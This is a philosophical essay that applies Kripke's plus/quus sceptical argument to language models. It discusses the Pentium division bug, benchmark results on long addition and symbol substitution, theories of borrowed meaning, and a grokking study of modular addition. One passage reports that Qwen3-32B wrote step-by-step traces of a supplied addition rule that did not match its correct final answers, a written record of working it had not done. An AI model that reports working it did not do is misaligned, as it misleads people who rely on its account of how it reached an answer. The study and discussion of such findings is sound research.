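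But we then have to say which purposes count. Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries while transferring the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* argues instead that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, because the engineers had used the wrong mathematical boundary when they defined the table. On Intel's account, the chip didn't match the table the engineers wanted, whereas on the other account it matched the table they had specified, but that table was wrong for division. Even then, we say that the chip was wrong, presumably because the engineers wanted the table only for division. The sceptic can ask what made it true that they meant division and not quivision. They had probably never worked out the affected divisions either, so appealing to the designers raises the same problem as Anna's case.

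The Pentium also shows that machines can compute the same function in different ways. In some cells of its lookup table, either of two digits would have led to the right quotient. Edelman observes that outside the five faulty columns, the chip's answers don't reveal which digit a cell held. Someone could find out by examining the chip under a microscope, much as researchers hope to learn how language models compute by recording their activations. But examining the chip can't show whether those digits are the right ones, because that depends on what the chip was for.

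### Correction by other people

In his own response, Kripke accepts that no fact about Anna alone makes it true that she means plus. He argues instead that we are entitled to say she does, roughly, when her answers agree with ours often enough and she accepts correction when they don't. Nicely discovered the chip's error in a similar way. He compared the new machines with older ones and wrote to other people about the disagreement, and nobody had to look inside the chip to conclude that it was wrong.

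Kripke said when we may call an answer correct, and offered no further fact that makes it correct. He denied that he was offering a theory on which the right answer is whatever most people would give. That would be the dispositional theory again, applied to a community instead of Anna. Communities also die before they finish reading very long numbers, and a whole community could forget the same carry. Many readers find his account unsatisfying, since we ordinarily think that a sum has a right answer even if nobody works it out.

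Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models and think this reply suits people better than models. A speaker belongs to a continuing practice of correction, while a model taking a test is judged against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. They add that the practice settles which answers count as correct without explaining what ability produces them. That seems right, but the contrast between speakers and models proves less, because people's corrections do reach models through training on answers that people have ranked. An answer can also be wrong by a community's standards even if whatever produced it can't learn from correction, as the Pentium's faulty quotients were.

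### Is addition simpler than quus?

Quus looks contrived, so we might favour the simpler hypothesis that Anna means plus. Kripke replied that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what Anna means.

The philosopher David Lewis had a version of the idea that avoids this reply. He held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, independently of what anyone thinks, and that a word means whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to people's use of the word. On this view, Anna means addition partly because addition is natural. The theory also implies, as we want, that the Pentium was dividing with occasional errors, because division fits the chip's behaviour almost perfectly and is far more natural than quivision.

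Naturalness alone can't determine which function a machine computes, though. Some shop tills round cash totals to the nearest five cents, so that items at 68 cents and 59 cents come to $1.25. Addition is a more natural function than addition with rounding, and the two never differ by more than two cents, but the till is working correctly because its owner wants it to round. People's purposes override naturalness when the two conflict, so naturalness seems to help only where use and purpose leave the matter open. That may be enough to rule out quus, since nobody has ever had a reason to quadd.

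Intel's repair shows that a correct table can also be simpler to build. The engineers put 2 in the five cells that needed it and in all the unused cells next to the region of 2s. This removed a jagged boundary and cut the rows of circuitry needed to store the table from 112 to 74. But the new table is correct because the chip divides correctly with it, and adding only the five missing entries would have achieved that too, with more circuitry.

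Many different settings of a neural network's weights would fit the same training examples, and the network's design and the training algorithm affect which of them training arrives at. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. If a network trained on sums of up to fifteen digits went on to add twenty-digit numbers correctly, its inductive bias would have favoured addition over the other functions that fit the examples. This would explain why the network continues as we do, but not why that is the correct way to continue, because a bias is another disposition, and a network could equally have a bias towards quus.

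Barman and colleagues discuss a related idea, that a learner could start with a general hypothesis and give it up only after finding a counterexample. They object that this assumes the words in the hypothesis keep the same meaning as the examples get larger, which the sceptic disputes.

Still, someone who thinks addition is the natural continuation might expect an ordinary learner to find it. We can test whether language models do.

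### One digit too many

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported early on, in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, that language models' performance on addition drops quickly as the number of symbols grows. Barman and colleagues measured the effect by controlling the length of the sums in training. They further trained several small and medium-sized models on 50,000 sums, with numbers of up to n digits, and tested them on 2,000 sums from each of three length ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some of their results.

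| Model | Longest numbers in this training (n) | Correct, up to n digits | Correct, 1–2 digits longer | Correct, 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column positions | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

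Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered most sums of up to fifteen digits but almost none of sixteen or seventeen, although a sixteen-digit sum uses the same method with one more column.

In the row "with column positions", the researchers also gave the model the column each digit belongs to. This information doesn't include how to carry, but it helped a great deal. They describe it as an inductive bias that constrains how the model extends its examples. So it seems engineers can partly build in the bias that leads a network to continue with addition, and ordinary text models appear to have little of it.

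Special encodings for whole numbers also helped, mainly just beyond the training length. With one encoding, GPT-2 small reached 99.5% within its training range and 58.3% one or two digits beyond it, but only 1.4% three or four digits beyond. Barman and colleagues also probed Llama-3.2-1B at the point where it is about to answer. After ordinary training, the probe recovered the sum's last digit only 12.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised this to 84.8%, but accuracy on longer sums still collapsed. The probes used numbers below 1,000, so they don't show how well the model represents longer ones. The researchers accept that their length test requires the model both to represent longer numerals and to apply the procedure to them.

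Other work suggests that models may not have one procedure for all lengths, even within their range. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, didn't learn a general algorithm for adding two numbers. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that further training produces a new mechanism for harder cases, but that length remains a problem.

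### Putting the rule in the prompt

Perhaps the models lack only a statement of the rule. Barman and colleagues tried supplying one. Their prompt described a procedure with two numbers A and B, a carry C and an output O. At each step, the model had to add the last digits of A and B to the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of O, remove the last digits of A and B, and start again with what was left. For 95 + 17 the steps are

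(95, 17, 0, "") → (9, 1, 1, "2") → (0, 0, 1, "12") → 112

The researchers asked the models for every step as well as the answer, and tested 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave the right sum 90% of the time with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0% over the same range. The smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits.

The rule did help Qwen3-32B with long sums. At 35 digits, the model got only 26% right when asked for the answer alone, and 14% when asked to make a brief plan and work step by step in its own way. The other models did worse with the rule than with the better of these two prompts at every length, except for one result for Qwen3-8B.

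Because the model had to write down its steps, the researchers could check whether it had used the rule. Most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit sums came without a correct execution of the rule. The paper's main text reports correct executions for only 24 of the 90 correct sums, and an appendix reports none, even under more lenient scoring. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In an example from the appendix, 55900 + 40560, the model shortened both numbers correctly but put a 0 at the front of O at every step, including the steps where the digit should have been 6, 4 or 9. Its last recorded state would have returned 100000, but the model answered 96460, which is correct. Across all lengths, Qwen3-32B recorded the new carry correctly in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its last step.

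The model gave the answer the supplied rule requires, but apparently not by following it. It may have used another method of addition it already had. A person who knows the column method might also pay little attention to somebody else's instructions, though she would probably not write down a false record of having followed them.

Barman and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler rule. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and told it to scan from left to right and change its answer to "false" at the first number that was not positive. The instruction improved its accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy collapsed on long ones. Training small networks to write out the intermediate steps of this scan made the collapse happen at longer lists but did not prevent it.

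### From eggs to ceramic blanks

A person who understands a calculation should be able to recognise it in a new setting. To test whether a language model can do this, Barman and colleagues took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and wrote a second problem with the same structure for each. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. In the second problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The model first had to express the egg problem as a formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the blanks, which gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3485.

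Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. So two models with similar test scores can differ a good deal in how well they can state a calculation in general terms and then carry it out.

The researchers then used larger numbers, up to thirteen digits long, and Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, though that model had found the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems. The decline seems to come mostly from errors in calculation. When Qwen3-32B received the same large values without having to use its formula, it got a similar 45.3% correct.

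Other tests in the paper separate knowing a rule from carrying it out. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of single arithmetic steps right. When it had to answer immediately, though, it solved only 27.5% of problems that combined one to five such steps. On yes-or-no geometry problems with the relevant criterion stated in the prompt, OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, slightly better than guessing, which would get about half right. It gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. On 190 simple addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0% of the time and the right formula 64.7%, though the scoring rejected correct formulas written in a different form.

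### New signs for old digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, asked whether models that already add well show signs of having a rule. They tested 12 models on sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has twenty digits. In one test they replaced the ten digits with other symbols, such as "Y" for "7". The rule for addition doesn't depend on how the digits look, so they reasoned that a model with the rule should do about as well as before.

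None of the models kept its score with new symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, GPT-4o from 93.39% to 9.59%, Gemini 2.0 Pro from 94.88% to 14.21% and DeepSeek-V3 from 98.92% to 16.14%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.34% to 0.57%. The paper's abstract gives 7.5% as the upper limit with new symbols, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 scored clearly above that.

The result is relevant to the formal-game view because a model that had mastered addition as a game with signs should have been affected by new signs as little as a chess player is by a new set of pieces, provided it could keep track of which new sign replaced which old one.

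That condition matters, however, because the test requires a model to translate the symbols as well as add. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which uses a similar task with sums of three to five digits, lists translation and addition as separate steps. Most people would want to do this on paper, and the model may also need to write out its steps. Yan and colleagues also used another language model to score how well models handled carries. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 75.0% to 2.4% with new symbols. The score of a version of Llama 70B trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, fell only from 68.6% to 40.8%. This smaller drop makes it harder to conclude from the first result that language models in general lack the rule.

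After further training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 97.2% of them right but none of the sums in new symbols. After training on sums in new symbols, it got 30.7% of those right but none of the ordinary ones, whereas a person who learned to add in Roman numerals would hardly forget how to add in ordinary numerals.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether a model that gets A + B right gets B + A right. Qwen2.5-7B failed this test on 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%. Its overall error rate nearly accounts for these failures, without assuming that it is ignorant of a basic law of arithmetic. It got 83% of sums right, so if its errors in the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14%, of pairs. The result does suggest that the model treats the two numbers differently, since a method that treated them alike would tend to fail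 on both orders together.

Their third test was about the length of the numbers. Yan and colleagues argue that anyone applying one rule should do no better as numbers get longer, and report that many models got worse at four to six digits and then better at eight to ten. The recovery is hard to see in their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy falls from 95% at four digits to 79% at nine, stays there until thirteen and then falls further. The same model did better when the sums came in everyday sentences, scoring 95% at eight digits compared with 84% on bare sums. Its performance on bare sums therefore understated what it could do.

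Stating the rules in the prompt usually made the models perform worse, as it did for most of Barman and colleagues' models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carries fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. Asking it to explain its approach before calculating left the score almost unchanged, at 72%.

### Would a perfect score answer the sceptic?

Kripke's problem of plus and quus doesn't predict anything about behaviour, although Barman and colleagues present the collapse on longer sums as what it predicts for a model that has learned only regularities tied to its training. Anna answers 125, as everyone expected, and the sceptic asks what makes that answer right. He would ask the same about a model that had never made a mistake, since some version of quus always departs from addition just beyond the longest sum anyone has tested. A model's success or failure on longer sums is therefore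 not evidence for or against his argument.

Calling the collapse a failure assumes that the sceptic's question has an answer. Some function matches everything Llama-3.2-1B prints, at sixteen digits as well as fifteen, and the model scores 100% when measured against that function. We say it fails because we measure it against addition.

The tests are evidence about the ability behind the answers. People also fail at long mental sums, and we usually say that they know how to add but lose their place. Slips might explain a model's errors too. Suppose that it applies a rule to each column with the same small chance of a slip. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit sum, so if Qwen3-32B gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. It got 39%, so slips could account for most of its decline. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B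 gives 0.82⁷, or about 25%, but the model got none right. For Llama-3.2-1B, a constant rate of slips can't explain a fall from 94% to 0.1% at the edge of its training range. Barman and colleagues similarly say that a system with the rule should get worse gradually.

This matters for theories on which a model's own dispositions fix what its "+" means. If Llama-3.2-1B's "+" means the function that best matches its output, it means a function that departs from addition at sixteen digits. A supporter of such a theory could argue that addition is the more natural function, but would then have to explain why it is still the best candidate when the model gets almost every longer sum wrong. The theory of borrowed meaning avoids this problem by holding that the model's "+" means addition because ours does, and that the model is bad at adding. But this theory needs people to mean addition by "+", which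 is what the sceptic questioned. Tanswell and Berg have applied the same paradox to the rules of formal proof.

Neither paper shows how well the leading models of 2026 add long numbers, because neither tested them. Barman and colleagues also switched off the mode in which the Qwen models reason at length before answering. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) did test commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on sums of increasing length. It treats long addition as a test of whether a model can stay focused through many repeated steps, much as we think of a tired person doing sums.

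A model that can run code can write a one-line program instead of doing the addition itself, and standard software will add whole numbers of hundreds of digits exactly. The model still has to identify the problem as addition and copy the numbers correctly. Its success would show little about whether it could have done the sum unaided, and a wrong answer needn't show that it misunderstood the problem. A model that sent 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 to a faulty Pentium would report the wrong quotient even if it understood division well.

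## GPT-2's "Three plus five equals" and meaning taken over from human speakers

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, the words "Three plus five equals" to continue. They printed the results in an appendix to *Climbing towards NLU* and judged from them that the problem was beyond GPT-2. They argued that it was also beyond any model trained only to predict text. The example supports the paper's more general claim that a model can't learn meaning from linguistic form, that is, from words without the things people use them to talk about. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, quotes their conclusion that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bender and Koller compared a model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping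 on people on land, and can imitate their use of "coconut" but can't connect the word with coconuts.

The prediction about sums has failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got nearly every ordinary sum right in Yan and colleagues' test. Bender and Koller could point out that it was trained on more than form, since its training included people's ratings of its answers. But SmolLM-135M, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, also did well on sums of up to six digits after further training on written sums.

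Arithmetic was a poor test of whether a system can learn meaning from form. In text, "eight" follows "three plus five equals" very regularly, and a system can learn that pattern without knowing what the words are about. Frege's player at the blackboard reached 5 + 7 = 12 without knowing what "5" has to do with fingers. So GPT-2's failure and later models' success are equally weak evidence on the question.

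Grindrod thinks a model can learn more from text than Bender and Koller allowed. A statistical analysis can recover hidden variables that explain a pattern, and some of these may concern meaning. In older models that represent each word as a vector, for example, the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same direction as those for "man" and "woman", although nobody labelled the words for gender. But these are links between words, not between words and things. Grindrod grants that a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would plausibly predict that language just as well.

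### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply starts from the fact that models learn from text people wrote, using words that already had a history. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam's standard example is Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, which has a different chemical composition from water. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on Earth used "water" for H₂O and people on Twin Earth used it for XYZ, though no difference in their beliefs could explain this. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to which liquid figured in the word's history.

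Kripke had given a similar account of names. Somebody first fixes what a name refers to, by pointing at the bearer or describing it, and other people then pass the name along. But Kripke required each new user to intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. If language models have no intentions, it seems they can't take over a name's reference in this way.

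Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that Kripke needed the intention to preserve reference only to secure continuity between earlier and later uses. Training also secures this continuity, Koch argues, because it shapes a model to use words just as its texts use them. Koch thinks that once a speaker has picked up a name, later uses refer to the same thing unless the speaker intends otherwise, a condition that a model without intentions meets automatically.

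Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as people. A person can call a beach ball red because she sees that it is, but a text-only model can't. Koch could instead claim that models use words in largely the same way, an option Green considers. This change would weaken Koch's position only slightly for numerals in written sums, since people also do such sums on paper, but it would weaken it more for numerals in reports of what someone has just counted.

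In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history, without intentions, isn't enough to fix what even "water" refers to. History may explain why our word refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since there was no XYZ here. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so he argues that the word's history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use the word only for pure samples. He answers that chemists' own use varies with what they are doing, so ordinary speakers would somehow have to defer to exactly the right uses. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had suitable intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them.

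### Inheriting a whole sentence

Even if "three", "plus", "five" and "eight" each have a suitable history, a string of them might not mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a sentence nobody has written before could inherit its meaning. They say that words a person writes have basic meaning, and that copies of those words have derivative meaning. For example, if a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them.

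A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies words. If it happens to print "Three plus five equals eight", each word has a meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald would say that the whole line has none, because the program did nothing to connect the words into a sentence. They are nearly as strict about a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one. Such a program would choose "eight" because "eight" sometimes follows "equals", regardless of which numbers were being added.

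A program could take an English sentence and replace each name with another chosen at random. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald think the new sentence inherits its words from one source and its structure from another. They suggest that a language model must pass on intelligibility, which a string has if somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. Their rough test is that models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so the intelligibility of the output seems to depend on that of the input.

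Green reaches a similar conclusion without a causal theory of reference. He borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that respects their grammar. Someone who repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") with some sense of which word is the noun has performed a phatic act, even if she doesn't know what the words mean. Her words keep their usual meaning, so her sentence may be true. Green argues that language models meet this minimal standard, so their words keep their usual meaning too. His argument covers words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by pointing at something. He considers that an advantage over Koch's argument, which deals with names and words for kinds of things. Green's argument presumably also covers "plus" and "equals".

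### A chain with nothing at its end

Number words raise a difficulty that "Shakespeare" and "water" don't. Shakespeare was at one end of a chain of causes that leads to our use of his name. The number eight, on the usual view, isn't anywhere and doesn't cause anything, so no chain can start from it. Paul Benacerraf made a related problem about mathematical knowledge famous in 1973. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a commentary on Mandelkern and Linzen, Baggio and Murphy ask what a word like "mathematics" would trace back to. They answer that it would trace back to concepts in people's minds, and they conclude that externalism fits only a narrow class of words.

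Koch's version allows an answer, because Kripke let descriptions fix reference. Kripke's example was π, introduced as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Someone could likewise introduce "eight" as the number after seven. The chain leading to a language model would then start from the act of introducing the word, an event that does have effects. But this description uses "seven", whose description uses "six", and so on down to the first number. It also relies on the word "after". If "one" meant two and "after" meant two more, the same descriptions would make "eight" mean sixteen, so order alone doesn't rule out the doubled numbers of the pupil who only ever added.

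Another answer extends what Koch says about words like "gold", which people can introduce with a sample by saying that gold is whatever is the same stuff as this. Someone could similarly introduce "eight" by pointing at a box of eggs and saying that there are eight of something when there are as many of them as eggs in the box. The chain then leads back to physical things, but the eggs matter only through the relation "as many as", which people ordinarily check by pairing things off or counting them.

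Ostertag's objection shows why the counting matters. Every box that contains eight eggs also contains seven, just as water contains oxygen, so the presence of eggs when people said "eight" can't by itself explain why the word means eight and not seven. It means eight because people say one number word for each egg and say "eight" when they reach the last one. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the history of "eight" goes back to a practice of counting rather than to a number. This seems to be the best repair of their view for arithmetic, but it changes the view, since the reference is now fixed by how people used the word and not by which object they were in contact with. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes the practice counting rather than quounting.

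Grindrod applies two other theories to language models, and both can avoid requiring a causal link to numbers if his versions are changed slightly. One is Gareth Evans's, which divides the users of a name into producers, who deal with its bearer and can add information about it, and consumers, who rely on what the producers have contributed. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use, and so use language meaningfully but parasitically.

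Nobody deals directly with the number eight, so Evans's theory needs a different idea of a producer for numbers. If producers are people who count things, a model that only handles text remains a consumer, as Grindrod says. If working out sums is enough, a model that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before contributes something new and has some claim to be a producer. Evans's theory doesn't settle this old disagreement between application and calculation.

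The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something for both speaker and hearer. That function gives the word content when it works through a mapping between signs and the world. A bee's dance, for example, sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. For numerals, this suggests that people kept using "eight" partly because a cook who hears that eight guests are coming can lay eight plates. The mapping is between the word and the size of a group, so the number itself need not cause anything.

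On Millikan's account, then, applied use fixes the content, but that use came before the model existed, as did the practice of counting and the box of eggs. Even if a model never counts anything, its "eight" will still mean eight because of how the people who wrote its training texts used the word. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a speaker must connect sums with counting to mean anything by them. But the claim so far is about what the printed sentence means, not whether the model means anything by it.

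A model can borrow meaning from human speakers even if that meaning doesn't come from application. Borrowing explains how meaning passes from people to a model, but not how people's words got it. A formalist can accept all of this and add that our numerals never had any meaning beyond their rules, so a model has nothing else to inherit. Frege and Thomae could have agreed that a photocopied numeral takes its meaning from the original. Green's argument is also neutral, because it assumes that "eight" has a conventional meaning in English without explaining what gives it one.

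### A sum nobody has written before

Suppose that a model prints

48,201,937,755 + 6,130,442,918 = 54,332,380,673

This is correct, and probably nobody has ever written it down. Nobody is likely to have counted that many things, and the last numeral probably doesn't have much of a history. But a long numeral is a string of familiar digits, and a convention about place value determines what any such string stands for, so it isn't a new name in the way that a baby's name is. Only the meanings of the digits and the convention have to be borrowed from human speakers, much as the history of the words "Plato" and "born" helps to explain a sentence that nobody had written before. Millikan can say the same about bees, which can dance for a patch of flowers that no bee has visited, because selection favoured a way of mapping dances to places rather than particular dances.

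The way models divide up text complicates this. Baggio and Murphy object that tokens often don't match the units that have a history of use. The software that prepares text for GPT-4, for instance, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". A model might split the answer above into 543, 323, 806 and 73. The token "543" has a history of standing for five hundred and forty-three, but here it contributes 54,300,000,000. Lederman and Mahowald answer this kind of worry by saying that a program trained on single letters could produce meaningful words if it reliably put the letters together into real ones. The pieces the program works with don't matter, as long as the output depends on the right large-scale feature of the text.

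The problem with this reply is that almost any string of digits is a numeral, and almost any three numerals in the pattern a + b = c make an intelligible sum. A program that filled the pattern with random numerals would resemble the program that replaces names, so Lederman and Mahowald seem committed to saying that its sums are meaningful, though nearly all would be false. Millikan's theory may imply otherwise. On Grindrod's reading, a word is meaningful on a given occasion only if its function helps to explain why it appears there, and nothing about the use of "9" explains why the program produced it rather than "8".

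Some new expressions aren't made from old parts. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and make up a name for him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life was recognisably Robespierre's. No text in its training used that name for Robespierre, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from one. One could do the same with arithmetic by asking a model to invent a word for a number and then calculate with it. If it writes that a glorp is three plus five, and later that a glorp plus one is nine, "glorp" seems to refer to eight.

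Koch's theory allows for this, since he thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by a description, and here every word of the description has a borrowed meaning. Lederman and Mahowald are more doubtful that human intentions can explain the meaning in such cases. The designers' intentions may explain why a very precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought of, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names. They argue that the user's intentions can't be essential either, because a randomly generated prompt might happen to contain the same request. They think the most promising appeal to human intentions is to the reader's, but then it is hard to explain why sentences that the wind leaves in sand mean nothing.

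### "3 + 5 = 9"

Suppose that GPT-2 had continued "Three plus five equals" with "nine". If the words have their ordinary meanings, the resulting sentence is false. This is the clearest advantage of borrowed meaning over the view that the output means nothing. Baggio and Murphy also want to be able to call a model's statements false, despite their objections to externalism. Otherwise, they warn, a statement would be false only under some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's sentence can be about the same subject as a person's, even though the model can't refer to anything. Millikan's theory also allows the output to be false, because a sign can have a function that it fails to perform. A sentence whose function is to give hearers true beliefs still has that function when it misleads them.

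The meaning that "+" takes over from human speakers doesn't show what the model was doing. Suppose two models both print "68 + 57 = 5", one because it normally adds but made a mistake, and the other because it correctly followed a procedure for quus. In both cases the borrowed meaning of "+" is addition, so both outputs are false for the same reason. Koch argues only that the words in a model's output refer, and he leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by them.

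Lederman and Mahowald discuss a theory called interpretationism, which would go further. It holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, which means that the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many kinds of situation and are easy to work out. The system needn't be conscious or have any particular internal structure. A language model that meets this standard could intend "glorp" to refer to eight, and could mean addition by "+".

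The test gives a mixed result for Llama-3.2-1B. The interpretation "it means addition" is easy to apply and predicts the model's answers well for sums no longer than those in its training, but it fails almost completely for slightly longer sums, where the model's accuracy collapsed. Lederman and Mahowald say that the early chatbot ELIZA had no beliefs, even if it fooled somebody for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table explains its conversation better than attributing beliefs to it does, and predicts its mistakes too. Whether a similar explanation is better than "it means addition" for a language model depends on how the model gets from 68 and 57 to its answer.

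## A small network that learned only addition of remainders

It is hard to find out how a language model gets from 68 and 57 to its answer, because adding is a tiny part of what the model does. Researchers have got much further with small networks that do nothing else. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network on addition modulo 113 and worked out how it reached its answers. To add modulo 113, you add as usual, divide by 113 and keep only the remainder. So 50 + 80 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

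The network is a transformer, the same general kind of network as a language model, but with a single layer. Its input is the signs for two numbers followed by "=", with no sign for the operation. Each of the 113 number signs enters as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. The sign for 12 isn't made up of signs for 1 and 2, and nothing about its form puts it next to the sign for 13. Power, Burda and colleagues had introduced tasks of this kind in *Grokking* (2022) and compared them to filling in a Sudoku, since the only clues to a symbol are the equations it appears in.

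This network's addition is about as pure a formal game as anyone could build, because the network has only ever exchanged signs for signs. Frege's player at the blackboard, by contrast, had presumably counted things at some time.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. After roughly 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues had named this delayed success "grokking". In one of their experiments, on division modulo 97, a network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same for the rest.

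### Adding by turning

If a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks is turned by 50 marks and then by 80, it stops where a turn of 17 would have left it. The total is 130 marks, but a full turn of 113 brings the wheel back to its starting position, so only the remainder of 17 affects where it stops.

The wheel can also turn k marks for each unit, where k is any whole number from 1 to 112. The number a then turns the wheel by ka/113 of a full turn. Adding 113 to a adds k full turns, so numbers with the same remainder still share a position. If we write w for the angle 2πk/113, the position of a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). This pair is a Fourier feature, and k is its frequency.

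Nanda and colleagues found such pairs in the vectors that the network assigns to its number signs. To get the position of a + b from the positions of a and b, one can use two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then has to score every possible answer c. A third identity gives the score:

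cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k isn't a multiple of it, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113. The highest-scoring c is therefore the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

For 50 + 80 with k = 14, the number 50 moves the wheel 700/113 of a full turn, which leaves it 22 marks past the start, and 80 leaves it 103 marks past the start. Together they make 125 marks, which is a full turn plus 12. The right answer, 17, also ends up at mark 12, so it scores 1. The wrong answer 25 ends up at mark 11 and scores 0.998, which leaves the network little margin for error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on whether models understand, describes the same weakness in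 a case where the right answer is 13 and a single circle gives 12 and 14 high scores too. The network solves this by adding up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The answer 25 scores −0.990 at k = 35, while 17 scores 1 at every frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to check that it relies on these frequencies. When they removed any one of the five from its outputs, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy. These results are much better evidence than Dalton had for carries in Olmo, where interventions mostly failed to change the answer.

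Once they knew the frequencies, the researchers could trace how these had developed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's success on its training sums depended increasingly on the five frequencies, although it still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, which steadily pushes all the weights towards zero during training, removed what was left of the memorised answers. So the network changed gradually from something like a lookup table into something that adds, and an interpretationist would have trouble naming the pass at which it began to mean addition.

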